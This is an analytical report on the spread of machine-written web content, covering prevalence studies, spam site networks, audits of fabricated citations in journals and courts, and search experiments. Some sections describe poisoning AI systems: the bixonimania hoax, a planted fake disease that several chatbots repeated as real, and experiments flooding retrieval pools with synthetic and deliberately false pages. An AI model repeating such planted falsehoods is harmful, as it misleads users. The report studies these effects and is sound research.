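The synthetic share of new articles, as measured by Graphite, has been level since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues find that prevalence has been rising faster than before. Both can be true, because Graphite measures what is added to the web and Visokay and colleagues measure everything on it. For example, if a collection of 100 human-written pages gains 20 pages a year, half of them synthetic, the synthetic share of new pages stays at 50 percent while the synthetic share of the collection rises to 10/120 = 8.3 percent after one year, 20/140 = 14.3 percent after two and 30/160 = 18.8 percent after three.

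But prevalence in this example rises by less each year (8.3 points, then 6.0, then 4.5). A constant machine-written share of new pages can explain why prevalence rises, but not why the rise has sped up. If both measurements are right, something else must have changed.

Pages in the archive may be getting replaced faster. The growth rates imply that prevalence averaged about 17 percent between January 2025 and August 2026. If half of all new pages were synthetic, adding 8 points a year would have required new pages to replace about a quarter of the archive annually (0.25 × (50 − 17) ≈ 8). The slower growth before 2025 would have required less turnover. Owners of shops and local businesses may also have adopted AI later than people who write articles, in which case Graphite's sample would miss the growth in their use of it.

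Detector error could also produce some of the conflict. If the newest models are harder to detect, Graphite's curve could flatten while the real share kept rising. But part of the acceleration comes from bilingual pages, where the measurement is weakest because Open Pangram made so many false positives. Prevalence on those pages rose by 2.7 points a year until January 2025 and by 9.2 points a year afterwards, the largest change in pace of any language group. Following the same pages over time would help to separate the explanations, but none of these studies did so.

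### Sites full of machine-written pages

The share of pages that are synthetic doesn't show how many come from bulk publishers like the wine-stain site's owner. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) addresses this by classifying whole sites, looking for those whose prose is mostly machine-generated with little human input. The rationale is that even if a detector is often wrong about single pages, it can still be right about a site, because if one source wrote all the pages, the correct results will outnumber the mistakes.

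Their system extracts the main text of each page, discards pages that are too short or that mostly repeat other pages on the site, and scores 15 of the remaining pages with Binoculars. A simple classifier uses the spread of those scores to judge whether the site is synthetic. He and Govindan tested the system on 10,000 sites from 2014 and on sites whose text they had replaced with a model's output. It wrongly flagged 0.12 percent of the human-written sites (including one that hosts the Bible, whose text is very predictable to language models) and missed about 2 percent of the synthetic ones.

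The second figure holds only for older models. When He and Govindan built 67 new sites with the September 2026 version of Wix, a commercial website builder, their system recognised none of them. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector caught all the Wix sites, but checking 100,000 sites with it would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. So they kept Binoculars and present their results as lower bounds.

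He and Govindan classified 117,069 sites from Common Crawl and found that 7.3 percent were mostly machine-written. The share rose from 2.0 percent among sites whose earliest sampled page was from the second half of 2022 to 25.0 percent among those from the first half of 2025. It was 20.9 percent for 2026, but that figure is based on only 2,839 sites, and they suspect that site owners who use newer models now escape detection.

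Many of these sites are not *synthetic spam sites*. Plumbers and health clinics have used language models to write the text around an appointment form, and some hobbyists run synthetic blogs about gemstones or bird care with no visible income. Still, 80 percent of the machine-written sites had a clear financial incentive, compared with 60 percent of the others. The machine-written sites were more likely to use AdSense, Google's entry-level advertising service (16.9 percent against 12.1), and less likely to include requests for subscriptions or donations (3.1 percent against 8.6). This pattern is consistent with owners expecting each visitor to come only once.

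A group of 18 sites, whose advertising income goes to a single account, publishes on a much larger scale than the owner of the wine-stain site. Each site covers a narrow subject, such as eggs, and has between 8,358 and 26,316 posts, all credited to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Together the 18 sites hold more than 290,000 posts. Another 32 sites look identical to one another and carry no advertising. They link to customers of a Russian network called SAPE, who pay for links to improve their search rankings.

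Some owners took over abandoned web addresses. HackySackGame.com showed only a placeholder page in 2013 and later hosted advice on injuries. The old address of the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies hosted blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. An address with a history can look more trustworthy to readers than a new one.

He and Govindan also checked whether people searching for advice would come across such sites. Between February and August 2025, they sent Bing 10,000 queries, each the title of an article on the how-to site wikiHow. For 43.8 percent of queries, at least one of the top ten results led to a mostly machine-written site, and for 63.5 percent, at least one of the top twenty did. Overall, 13.6 percent of the sites they could classify were mostly machine-written. These sites had a median rank of 12, against 11 for the others, so Bing hardly seemed to demote them.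 Content farms have always targeted how-to questions, and the share could be much lower for other searches, such as those for a government form.

Before anyone had samples like these, the usual evidence was a list of sites. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, keeps a running count of AI-generated news sites, and He and Govindan cite an undated count of 1,254. Advertisers can use such a list to avoid those sites, but it can't show what share of news sites are AI-generated, because nobody knows how many NewsGuard's staff checked. The count can also rise just because they search harder.

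### What has changed in the writing

Bestvater and colleagues counted phrases and punctuation typical of AI on dated web pages published since ChatGPT's release. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, a group of words typical of AI writing, such as "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 12 to 26, and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4. The group of words had already reached 26 by early 2024, but em dashes did not rise sharply until 2025. The 2023 baseline probably rests on few pages, because only pages published in the previous few months could qualify. Some of the increase may also come from people picking up habits from the text they read.

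Dolezal and colleagues tested six more serious effects that people fear from AI text. They turned each into something they could measure in every monthly sample, then checked whether the measure rose or fell with the share of AI text. They also asked US adults, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, whether they agreed that each effect was happening. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfect linear relation, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were really none.

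| Feared effect | Monthly measure | Correlation with AI share | p-value | Adults who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer distinct ideas | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 | 60.9% |
| More falsehoods | Rate of incorrect statements | −0.19 | 0.27 | 75.1% |
| Artificial cheerfulness | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72.0% |
| Fewer links to sources | Density of outbound links | −0.12 | 0.48 | 69.9% |
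| Longer, emptier text | How far the text compresses | −0.02 | 0.89 | 60.7% |
| One uniform style | Similarity of style between pages | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83.0% |

Most respondents believed in all six effects, but Dolezal and colleagues found significant evidence for only two, the narrower range of ideas and the more positive tone. With six tests, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by luck is about one in four, but both of these p-values are low enough to pass a threshold six times stricter. The 75.1 percent figure for falsehoods may be a misprint, because the published shares who agreed, were neutral and disagreed add up to 110 percent.

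Passing that test doesn't show that AI text caused the change. The AI share rose from about zero to 35 percent between 2022 and 2025, so anything else that rose steadily in those years would correlate with it. If companies put more marketing pages online, for example, the average page would have become more cheerful even if people had written every word. Neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other, so 33 monthly samples contain less information than 33 unrelated ones, and the true p-values are probably higher than those in the table. A better test would be whether the tone rose most in the months when the AI share rose most.

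Dolezal and colleagues also compared AI pages with other pages from the same period, which avoids the problem of shared trends. The AI pages averaged 0.70 for positivity, about twice the 0.34 of the others. If AI caused the whole difference, a 35 percent share of AI pages would raise the average score from 0.34 to 0.47. However, He and Govindan found that machine-written sites are more often commercial, and businesses have always described their own services positively, so part of the difference may come from the type of site. A fair comparison would use similar sites, such as two plumbers' pages, one written by AI and the other by the plumber.

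AI pages were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, but this figure overstates the loss of diversity across the web. Both scores were low (0.070 and 0.053, where 1 means identical) because two random webpages usually have little in common, whoever wrote them. When 35 percent of pages are AI-generated, only about one pair in eight consists of two AI pages (0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 0.12). If an AI page and a human page are no more alike than two human pages, the average similarity rises from 0.0526 to 0.0547, or 4 percent. A random sample could easily miss a larger loss within one subject, since 5,000 articles on wine stains may all give the same advice while the web as a whole remains varied.

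The four null results are weak evidence that nothing happened. With 33 months of data, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more than half the time. The correlation for uniform style, 0.24, is in the feared direction and could reflect a real but modest effect. It is also compatible with the phrase counts, because a few expressions can spread widely while writing remains varied in other respects. The correlation for falsehoods is in the opposite direction, so these data don't suggest that the average new page has become less accurate. But the total number of errors still doubles if people publish twice as many pages at the same error rate.

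The survey statement about falsehoods also concerned what respondents themselves encountered, whereas Dolezal and colleagues sampled pages regardless of whether anyone reads them. Someone who gets most of her information from search results and social media could be seeing more false claims even if the average page is as accurate as before. Regular AI users were less worried than people who rarely used AI. Among respondents who took a side, 76.2 percent of regular users agreed with the statements, compared with 88.3 percent of rare users. Dolezal and colleagues suggest that the more immediate danger is a loss of trust in everything online.

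## Audits of fabricated citations

The accuracy of web pages is hard to measure because somebody has to decide which of their statements are true. References are easier to check, since the cited work either exists or doesn't, and scholarly databases list hundreds of millions of works. Four research groups have used such databases to look for fabricated citations in academic papers. Their totals differ widely, but all four found rapid growth.

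### Why a false reference looks right

A language model that hasn't learned or looked up a reference guesses it, as the chatbots did with Kalai's dissertation. It combines words typical of titles in the field, names of people who publish in it, a likely journal and a recent year. In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) point out that these references often have correct formatting, real researchers' names and plausible dates. They cite earlier experiments in which models made up 30 to 69 percent of their references on biomedical topics. The rate in published papers is far lower, presumably because many authors find their own references or delete the false ones.

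In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) reproduce a false reference from computing education research. The title, "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", belongs to a real paper, and the reference gives the right conference and digital identifier. But the three authors it names, all prominent in the field, didn't write the paper. Of the 30 false references that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 17 were hybrids like this one, with a real title and at least some wrong authors. The other 13 seemed to be entirely made up. Audits differ on whether to count hybrids as fabricated, because a hybrid leads to a real work.

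Fabricated citations tend to name well-known researchers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, linked some of the names in false references to real researchers on arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review. These researchers had 68.8 percent more publications than those named in comparable real references. A reviewer who recognises a well-known name has less reason to look the paper up.

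### Counting what the databases can't find

The largest audit, by Zhao and colleagues, covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, similar sites for biology (bioRxiv) and social science (SSRN), and a 10 percent sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

The researchers first searched for each title in an index built from two open catalogues, which matched 95.1 percent of the references. Most of the rest were news articles, websites or references whose titles the software had extracted wrongly, rather than fakes. After a language model had removed the non-academic items and repaired the titles, 1.54 percent remained unmatched. They then looked these up in Google Scholar.

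Even after all this, an unmatched title may belong to a real article in an obscure journal. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't label any single reference as fabricated. The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022, so they take that level as the rate of ordinary errors and count only the excess. They use a regression, but the idea is simple:

fabricated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

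For example, if 0.5 percent of titles were unmatched in 2021 and 0.8 percent in 2025, the estimate would be 0.3 percent, but it would not show which references were false. Visokay and colleagues similarly used old web pages to measure how often their detector wrongly flags human writing.

By August 2025, an estimated 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv were fabricated, as were 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN. That came to about 12,700 fabricated references that month, 8,140 of them in PubMed Central (scaled up from the sample). Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 for all of 2025, assuming that the trends continued to December.

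The steepest rise in fabricated citations began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, even though chatbots were getting better at searching the web. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the new search tools and research assistants also led more authors to let software compile their references. The number of errors can grow even as the error rate falls if people ask for many more references.

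The typical affected paper has a false reference or two among dozens of real ones. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to a tenth) rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. This distribution rules out the possibility that a few thousand papers full of fakes produced the total.

The subtraction attributes anything that made titles harder to find after 2022 to language models. Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that language models were a major cause. Across arXiv's subfields, the fabricated share correlated at 0.44 with an estimate of how much authors used language models to write their abstracts, and individual papers with stronger signs of such use also had more unmatched references. These correlations support their explanation of the rise but can't confirm the size of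 the total.

Existing checks stop only a minority of the fakes. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2 percent of the references in such manuscripts were fabricated, several times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators don't systematically check references, but they reject papers for other faults, and careless papers tend to have both. Even so, 78.8 percent of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv got past moderation, according to the estimate. (arXiv has since introduced sanctions, as The Decoder notes.)

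Peer review removed few of the fabricated references that reached it. Zhao and colleagues found the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3 percent of the fabricated references were still there. This figure leaves out any that editors stopped by rejecting the whole paper. Some of the unmatched references may also be real works missing from the databases, which an editor would rightly leave alone. The top tenth of journals by impact had clearly lower rates and the bottom tenth clearly higher ones, with no consistent trend in between.

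### The *Lancet* audit

Topaz and colleagues instead used the identifying numbers that PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, gives each paper it lists. Many journals include these numbers in their reference lists. The 2.47 million open-access papers that the researchers examined, which PubMed Central had published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026, had 125.6 million references, 97.1 million of them with a PubMed number. For each of those, software compared the title in the reference with the title that PubMed lists under the number.

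Many mismatches were harmless. For example, "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID" was probably a careless shortening of a real title. Automatic filters and a language model removed cases like this. The system then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Google Scholar and two other databases. It classed a title as fabricated if none of the four had it, and as an ordinary error if the work existed under another number.

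The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Most affected papers had only one or two, but Topaz described one in which 18 of 30 references were fake, according to HealthDay. He told ThePrint that 98.4 percent of the flagged papers remain uncorrected, which leaves about 45 that have been corrected or withdrawn.

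Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and estimated that about 91 percent of the references the system flags as fabricated really are. On that basis, some 360 of the 4,046 may be genuine works or ordinary mistakes. The reviewers didn't measure how many fakes the system had missed. The audit also couldn't determine the cause in each case. According to Practical Neurology, Topaz and colleagues mention deliberate misconduct, careless use of AI, and paper mills (businesses that sell ready-made papers) as possibilities.

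### Why the two totals are so far apart

Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated citations in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. The size of the collections doesn't explain the difference, since Zhao and colleagues' sample implies that the archive grows by about 55,000 papers a month, while Topaz and colleagues' collection grew by about 66,000.

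Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed number, which probably explains most of the gap. A work that doesn't exist has no number of its own, so they could catch a fake only if a person or software had attached another paper's number to it. Any fake without a number was among the 28.5 million references they excluded. They describe these as mostly websites, books and reports, but if one in a thousand were fabricated, that would add 28,500 fakes, seven times the number they found.

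The filters widen the gap because each one is likely to discard some fakes as well as harmless mistakes. Topaz and colleagues needed strict filters because they were accusing particular papers, whereas Zhao and colleagues only needed to estimate the overall excess. The *Lancet* total is therefore close to a minimum, since it counts specific references that other people can check. Zhao and colleagues' total is a better guide to the scale of the problem, as long as nothing else raised the unmatched rate. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), *Nature* has reported that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might include invalid AI-generated references, which is closer to the scale Zhao and colleagues found.

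Zhao and colleagues' estimate could also be too low. Their method searches for titles, so it passes any hybrid with a real title. They consider this a minor omission. Hybrids made up more than half of the fakes in Denny and colleagues' audit, but the sample was small and came from one field, and they had specifically looked for real titles with the wrong authors. Zhao and colleagues' Google Scholar step also accepts a title if several papers cite it consistently, so a fake that enough authors have copied would pass as real.

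### Two audits checked by hand

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on computational linguistics in 2024 and 2025. Many of the authors at these conferences study language models for a living. The researchers' software picked out references that mentioned arXiv or the conferences' own archive and compared each title with the titles in several databases:

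similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed / length of the longer title)

If the best match for a reference scored below 0.9, the auditors checked the reference by hand. A 60-character title could have six wrong characters without being checked. This threshold flagged 2,950 papers, but only 295 of them contained a false reference. About one in 18 papers with a single flagged reference contained a false one.

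The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, or from 0.28 to 2.59 percent of papers. At the last of the six meetings, the rate was 3.7 percent, about one paper in 27. These rates are much higher than the one in 458 that Topaz and colleagues found for 2025. Zhao and colleagues also found more fabrication in computer science than in most fields, but part of the difference must come from the method, since Sakai and colleagues didn't require a PubMed number.

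Denny and colleagues checked 113,588 references from computing-education papers published between 2021 and April 2026. Automatic matching and a first round of manual checks left 464 suspicious references, of which they confirmed 30 as false. These appeared in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. At the field's largest conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of false references rose from 3 to 17 in a year. One careless author can noticeably change counts this small, and a single paper at another conference had seven of the 30.

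False alarms were common here too. In one batch of 828 references whose authors didn't match the publisher's records, the largest group was 229 references that were correct in the printed paper but garbled in the publisher's database.

| Audit | Papers checked | What counts as false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million in four collections, 2020–2025 | Excess of titles that no database has | About 147,000 references in 2025 |
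| Topaz and colleagues | 2.47 million in biomedicine, 2023–early 2026 | Reference with a PubMed number whose title no database has | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 in computational linguistics, 2024–2025 | Reference that a manual search can't identify | 295 papers |
| Denny and colleagues | 5,225 in computing education, 2021–April 2026 | Reference with invented details, confirmed by hand | 30 references in 14 papers |

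### Invented cases in court

A lawyer who cites a non-existent case faces an opponent who gains by exposing it. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of the resulting decisions. It held about 712 cases at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 from around the world on 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

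Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists cases in which a court discussed the use of AI and, with a few exceptions, found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. Charlotin says he doesn't track every fake citation in court filings, so fakes that nobody noticed are missing. Some entries concern other kinds of error. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis of 3,609 errors in US cases, of which 53 percent were invented citations. Most of the rest were misdescriptions of real cases or false quotations. People without a lawyer are the largest group responsible. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, counted 885 US entries for them in October, compared with 587 that involved lawyers.

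Unlike the academic figures, the court figures have begun to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. He doesn't consider the problem a major one and mainly credits better AI models for the decline. Lawyers may also have become more careful after seeing colleagues fined. The recent counts may still grow, because some decisions are added late. The database gained 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November but had only 117 for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries must be decisions from earlier quarters.

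The fall in court cases is compatible with the rise in journals. Papers often take many months from draft to publication, so those Topaz and colleagues found in early 2026 probably contain references generated by 2025 tools. If better models explain the fall in the courts, the rate in journals should also start to drop later.

### How a false item spreads

Authors can cite a non-existent paper without having used a language model. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly a 2024 conference paper. No such paper appeared at the conference, and they found no similar title elsewhere. At least two later papers cite it.

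A false reference can spread when a search engine that reads reference lists creates an entry for the cited work. Someone else searches for the title, finds the entry and imports it into her bibliography software. Her paper then makes the work look better established to the next person who searches. Zhao and colleagues found that references to works listed in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them have become much more common since 2024 in all four of their collections.

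Copying on this scale is plausible because many authors don't open the sources they cite. Sakai and colleagues describe a real paper on AI safety whose entry had the wrong arXiv number, and hundreds of later references repeat the mistake. They therefore oppose automatically penalising authors for false references.

Fabricated legal citations can appear in judges' orders, which carry more authority than lawyers' filings. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi who cited a non-existent appeal decision in an order after a clerk used an AI tool. In October 2026 an appeals court took the case away from him. An Oklahoma judge has admitted to citing two non-existent cases in an order. Lawyers look to judges' orders for statements of the law, so a false citation in one is more likely to mislead than the same citation in a brief.

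To follow a falsehood from its start, Osmanovic Thunström of Chalmers Industriteknik, a Swedish research organisation, and her colleagues invented a disease called bixonimania in early 2024. According to Smithsonian magazine, they published two blog posts and two preprints about it under a lead author whose name translates as "lying loser". The papers also contained references to *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons*, so a person who read them would have spotted the joke.

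Futurism reports that several AI systems, including Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, nevertheless presented the disease as real. ChatGPT described it as probably made up on one occasion and as real a few days later. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says she hadn't expected preprints to have so much influence, since anything can end up on a preprint server.

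*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the preprints as genuine in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted it. According to aicentral, the journal's own checks had missed the problem, and the retraction followed an inquiry from *Nature*. A popular thread about the hoax falsely said that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. Aicentral traces that number to OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives each day.

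Using an invented word made the test unusually easy to fail, because anyone who searched for "bixonimania" at first would have found only what the team had written. A false claim about diabetes would appear among thousands of accurate pages. The experiment shows that a false claim can spread from a preprint to a chatbot and a journal, but not how often this happens.

### One faulty output and many doubtful references

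A reader can find out that a citation is fabricated by looking up that one reference. She doesn't need to know how many other fabricated citations there are, whereas she could find fault with the site owner's wine-stain articles only if she knew how many there were.

The damage to trust is collective, however. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central implies that about one reference in 370 is false. A reader who spent two minutes checking each reference would need more than 12 hours, on average, to find a false one. Hardly any reader has a reason to do this, so most will either trust every reference or become a little more suspicious of all of them, including the real ones. At the same pace, an author can check a list of 50 references in under two hours, and software can do most of the searching.

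Looking up a reference shows only that the work exists. The bixonimania preprints existed when the *Cureus* paper cited them, so they would have passed this check. Zhao and colleagues think a more common problem is a real work cited for a claim it doesn't support, and detecting this requires reading the work.

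## Experiments and observations on search

A search engine shows a person ten or twenty pages out of billions, so synthetic pages affect her mainly when they reach that short list. Researchers have studied this by adding synthetic pages to small collections and watching the rankings change, and by examining the results of live search engines. Synthetic pages easily crowded out the others in the experiments, but did so much less on Google in 2025.

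### Twenty synthetic pages per question

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports the most direct experiment. The researchers, who work for the search company Naver, drew 1,000 questions at random from MS MARCO, a standard collection of search questions with human-checked answers. For each question, they downloaded ten pages that Google returned. They then used GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model of the kind a content farm might use, to write twenty new articles per question. They instructed it to act as a search-optimisation specialist, merge a random selection of the ten pages into one article and include their most distinctive keywords.

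The researchers added the articles one at a time and tested two ways of ranking the growing pool. One was BM25, a long-established formula that scores a page by how often it contains the query's words, giving rare words more weight. The other was a language model, again GPT-5-nano, which ordered the pages by meaning. The same model then answered the question from the top ten pages, and a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, compared its answer with the one in MS MARCO.

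| Synthetic pages added to the ten originals | Synthetic share of pool | Synthetic share of top ten (keyword ranker) | Synthetic share of top ten (language-model ranker) | Correct answers (keyword ranker) | Correct answers (language-model ranker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 10 | 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
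| 20 | 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

With all twenty synthetic articles in the pool, choosing pages at random would put between six and seven of them in the top ten on average. Both rankers put about eight there, so each synthetic page was roughly twice as likely as each original to reach the top ten. The effect in the second row of the table is stronger than it looks, because only five of the fifteen pages in that pool were synthetic. They could fill at most half of the top ten, and they nearly did.

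The first few synthetic pages took most of the places that the originals lost. Under the keyword ranker, each of the first five took an average of 0.86 places from the originals, each of the next five took 0.50, and each of the last ten took 0.13. By then, a new article mostly displaced other synthetic articles, although it contained the same kind of text as the first. Likewise, if a site owner published thousands of near-identical articles on wine stains, the articles would compete mainly with each other.

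About two original pages per question were still in the top ten at the end, so Yu and colleagues overstate the result when they describe both rankers as relying almost exclusively on AI-generated evidence. With the language-model ranker, increasing the number of synthetic pages from ten to twenty raised their share of the top ten by only four percentage points.

### Accurate pages from the same few sources

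The share of correct answers stayed between 67.7 and 70.9 percent throughout. With 1,000 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the small rises and falls are weak evidence of a real change.

The synthetic pages also scored better than the originals by the experiment's own standard. GPT-5-mini judged 66.8 percent of them correct, compared with 51.7 percent. This is plausible because an article that merges several pages can include the right answer if any of them did. An editor who compared each new article with a typical original would have had good reason to accept it, and someone who monitored only the final answers would not have noticed a problem.

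The number of independent sources fell. The twenty articles contained only what was in the ten originals, plus anything the model added. A reader who finds eight pages in agreement will naturally treat them as eight confirmations. Suppose that pages on some yes-or-no question are right 70 percent of the time, and that the reader has no opinion beforehand. If five writers reach the same answer independently, the odds that it is right are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If four of the five pages are rewrites of the first, the odds are only 7 to 3. Each rewrite is as accurate as its source, but a reader who counts the rewrites as independent will be much more confident than she should be.

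This experiment is a clear example of how innocuous outputs can add up to a diffuse harm, but it doesn't establish the size of that harm. Yu and colleagues infer the loss of variety from the synthetic share of the results rather than measuring how much the pages' content overlapped. The originals weren't ten independent sources either, since human writers also copy from one another. The researchers also designed the synthetic articles to depend on the originals, whereas a plumber who uses a language model to write up his own experience adds a new source.

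### False pages

In a second version of the experiment, the model wrote an attention-grabbing article without seeing the originals, and a further step replaced names and numbers with plausible false ones. These pages made up 14 percent of the keyword ranker's top ten after five additions, 24 percent after ten and 19 percent after twenty. With the language-model ranker, their share was below 0.1 percent in every round that Yu and colleagues report. The model that wrote the answers hardly ever cited these pages. Accuracy under the keyword ranker fell from 68.2 to 65.6 percent, which could be chance.

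Yu and colleagues conclude that the language-model ranker detects and suppresses pages written to be false. But GPT-5-mini judged 38.4 percent of these pages correct, so a ranker that sorted pages by accuracy would have let many through. This ranker excluded nearly all of them, which suggests that something other than accuracy affected its ranking. Unlike the earlier articles, these pages didn't use text or keywords from pages that Google had already selected. A better test would take the articles that did well and change only the facts. Until someone runs that test, we don't know whether a language-model ranker can exclude a false page modelled closely on a good one.

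The keywords also limit what we can conclude from the first version, because the researchers had in effect written the pages to suit the keyword ranker. Another limitation is that a language model judged correctness, and *Perplexity Trap* (2025) cites several studies in which model judges overrated machine-written text. Yu and colleagues reduced this risk by using a stronger model as the judge and giving it a reference answer, but the judge's bias could still account for some of the 15-point gap between synthetic and original pages.

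The main difference between the experiment and real search is that the experiment did not use a live search engine. Its rankers selected from at most thirty pages, based only on the text. Google selects from an enormous index and can also use information about who links to a page and the past conduct of its site. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their findings need testing on the live web.

### Why some rankers place machine text higher

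The keyword ranker's behaviour was surprising in one respect because keyword rankers had mostly placed human text higher in an earlier experiment. *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes that experiment, in which Llama 2 and ChatGPT rewrote existing passages without changing their meaning. Both models rewrote 5,183 scientific abstracts, and Llama 2 also rewrote about 110,000 Wikipedia passages. Human raters compared 100 pairs and found the two versions equally relevant to the query in 99 of them. The researchers then mixed originals and rewrites in one collection and ran searches on it.

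Dai and colleagues tested keyword formulas against *neural retrievers*, which convert the query and each passage into lists of numbers and compare them, so a passage can match without sharing any words with the query. On the scientific abstracts, the neural retriever Contriever ranked a relevant rewrite by Llama 2 first for 31.0 percent of queries and a relevant original first for 24.0 percent. BM25, a keyword formula, ranked a relevant rewrite first for 21.0 percent and a relevant original first for 26.7 percent. They suggest that people phrase their queries more like human text than like machine text. Yu and colleagues' articles probably escaped this disadvantage with keyword formulas because the model had inserted the right keywords.

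The difference was larger in the models that many search systems use to reorder their first results. One such model, monoT5, put a relevant rewrite first for 39.7 percent of queries and a relevant original first for 19.7 percent. Dai and colleagues call this tendency *source bias* and attribute it partly to *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Machine text has low perplexity, and neural retrievers are built on language models, so they might handle such text more easily. *Perplexity Trap* develops this explanation.

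Later experiments point to the retrievers' training instead. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, noticed that all the neural retrievers in the original experiment had been trained on MS MARCO, where human annotators have marked passages as relevant to particular queries. So they tested Contriever without that training. On the same abstracts, it ranked a relevant original first for 27.7 percent of queries and a relevant rewrite first for 22.7 percent, whereas after training it had favoured the rewrites. They also measured perplexity with the trained retrievers' internal representations, and it matched relevance barely better than chance.

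Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, testing three retrievers on 14 collections. The retrievers leaned towards machine text in 16 of the 42 combinations before training on MS MARCO and in 38 afterwards. The researchers think the increase occurs because the passages that annotators marked as relevant are, on average, more fluent and more specific than the rest of the collection. A retriever can therefore learn to treat fluency as a sign of relevance, and machine text is fluent. Valentini (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, likewise finds that retrievers learn from annotated data to prefer certain kinds of document, regardless of relevance.

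Fluency can't fully explain the bias toward machine-written pages. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, Huang and colleagues found correlations of only −0.02 to −0.03 between a document's perplexity, a proxy for fluency, and its score. If training causes the bias, a search company can reduce it without working out which pages are machine-written. Huang and colleagues did this both by choosing training examples with more similar writing and by removing the part of each passage's numerical representation that reflects the difference in writing.

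### Ten rounds of searching and answering

The results of one search might affect the next if people publish chatbots' answers and chatbots then retrieve them. None of these experiments on source bias included that loop, but *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) simulated it. The researchers started with a store of human-written documents and 200 questions from each of four collections. Five language models first answered every question from memory, and the researchers added the answers to the store. The models then searched the store and answered again, and the researchers added those answers too, continuing in this way for ten rounds.

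At first, the synthetic text improved search. On one set of trivia questions, the proportion for which BM25 found the right answer in the top five documents rose from 62.5 to 82.0 percent. Later rounds reversed the gain, and on the two collections for which Chen and colleagues give averages, this measure fell by 21.4 and 19.4 percent between the first round and the last. The top documents also became more alike in wording. By the end, less than a tenth of the top fifty were written by humans.

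That last result depends a good deal on the simulation's design. If every round added five answers per question, as the first did, ten rounds would produce fifty documents tailored to each question, enough to fill the top fifty results. In the simulation, everyone also published every answer, and no search company changed its ranking or removed anything.

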